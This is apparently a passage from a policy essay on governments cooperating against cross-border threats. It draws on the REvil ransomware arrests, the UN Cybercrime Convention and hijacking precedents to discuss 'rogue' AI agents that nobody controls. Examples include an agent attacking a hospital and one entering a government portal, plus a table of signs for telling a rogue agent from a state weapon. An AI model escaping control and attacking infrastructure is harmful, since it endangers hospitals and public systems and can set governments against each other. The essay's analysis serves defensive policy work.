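A hijacker had to be on board the plane, but ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, can attack over networks from a country that tolerates them. In 2021, the DarkSide gang's attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the United States, and in July REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and demanded $70 million. President Biden told Vladimir Putin that he expected Russia to act when the United States gave it information about particular Russians.

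On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had arrested 14 alleged members of REvil after a request from American authorities. It had searched more than two dozen addresses and seized 426 million roubles, more than $600,000 in American currency and 20 expensive cars, according to Krebs on Security (2022). American officials welcomed the arrests and said that one of the men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022) reported. That month Russia also worked with American police agencies to arrest four members of another hacking group, Infraud, whose crimes had caused estimated losses of $560 million.

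A source told the news agency Interfax that Russia would not hand over REvil members with Russian citizenship to the United States, according to *Russia arrests, dismantles REvil hacking group at US request*. Russia was in effect choosing to prosecute them itself, as the Hague Convention would have allowed it to do with a hijacker.

About 100,000 Russian troops were stationed near Ukraine at the time. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called the arrests "Russian ransomware diplomacy". He read them as an offer to keep helping with investigations if the United States did not impose severe sanctions over an invasion. Saalman's *Developments in governance of cyberspace and the impact of the war* mentions that interpretation but also takes the arrests as a sign that Russia was willing to cooperate with an adversary on some rules. Both readings may be right, but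 later events fit Alperovitch's better.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The White House withdrew from a joint working group on cybercrime in March, according to Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council, quoted in TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity* shows that Khramov had already complained in April 2022 that Washington had closed the channel. He had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans and said little about the invasion, but his account of who left the group is plausible.

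A defence lawyer soon said that the case had stalled because the United States was not cooperating, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports*. Russian media also reported that the authorities would not charge the men with attacks on Americans or American businesses, according to SC Magazine's *Russia nixes US charges against REvil defendants as cooperation fizzles*. In 2025 a court convicted four of them of financial fraud and computer crimes and sentenced them to five years in prison, but released them for time already served, CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reported. Many of the West European courts that tried hijackers in the 1970s gave sentences no harsher than these.

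The episode met some of the six conditions. American officials did not have to accuse the Russian state of running REvil, and the two governments could talk. But Russia was not losing much to these gangs, whose victims were mainly abroad, so the United States had no equivalent threat. Russia had reason to help only while it hoped for something in return, which tied the arrests to the dispute over Ukraine. Cuba, by contrast, kept punishing hijackers after ending its agreement with Washington, partly because it had aircraft of its own to lose.

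On this point rogue agents are closer to hijackers than to REvil. A criminal gang can stay safe by leaving its host country's companies alone, and its members have families and bank accounts there. An agent that nobody controls has no such ties. In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation could resume under a 1999 legal assistance treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). That treaty had existed all along and had not kept the two governments working together.

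Rivals have nevertheless continued to write rules together. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which grew out of a Russian proposal, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Dozens of governments signed it there, including Russia and China, but the United States did not. The convention needs forty ratifications to take effect. Members must make it a crime to break into computers or damage data intentionally and without right. They must also name a contact who is available at all hours and help each other preserve electronic evidence. A state that refuses to extradite a suspect only because he is its citizen must submit the case to its prosecutors if the requesting state asks. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the duty to share evidence against dissidents.

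The rules on evidence would help C, which could ask B to preserve the servers' data before anyone erased it. The rules on crimes might not help much, because they concern people who act intentionally and nobody intended the attack on the hospital. A careless developer may have broken some other law, but C could find, as the English judge did in the 1956 opium case, that it had no offence to try despite obvious wrongdoing.

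The United Nations has also encouraged governments not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts committed through computer networks. This norm would describe B's duty well, but it is voluntary, and Saalman reports that both sides broke it during the war in Ukraine.

### Facts that would decide how governments react

Officials will probably have to judge an attack before investigators finish. On the day Russia announced the REvil arrests, hackers defaced many Ukrainian government websites. Before anyone had clearly established who did it, David Salvo, a Russia specialist at an American research group, saw reason to suspect Moscow, because it had used such methods before and seemed to want a pretext for invasion. These circumstances counted for more than the technical evidence. In an incident with an AI agent, the following facts would probably matter most.

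| Fact about the incident | Suggests a common nuisance | Suggests a rival's weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | The agent also does serious damage in its country of origin | It spares that country and its allies |
| Targets | They are scattered, or of no use to a government | They include military networks, state secrets or a rival's power supply |
| Timing | Relations are calm | Troops are moving or a crisis is under way |
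| Warning | The developer or its government raises the alarm first | They stay silent until the victim identifies the model |
| Evidence | Investigators whom the victim trusts can read the logs | The developer's government keeps the logs secret |
| Response | The host country disconnects the servers within hours | Attacks continue from the same country after a request to stop them |
| Value of the model | Anyone can download it | It is secret and more capable than the host country's own |

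A government could fake some of these signs. It might let its agent deface a few websites at home, but it is unlikely to let the agent disable its own hospitals. Serious damage in the country of origin is therefore better evidence that an agent is rogue than a government's denial. Access to the logs is also persuasive if someone other than the developer chooses the investigators. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose them itself.

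Timing could matter more than anything else. If the agent that entered the Australian portal had instead entered a Chinese government system during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have had little time to find out what it was looking for and strong reasons to assume the worst.

The RAND players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the hospital example, B could likewise disconnect the servers, because it would want them off its network whether A had lost control of the agent or had sent it.
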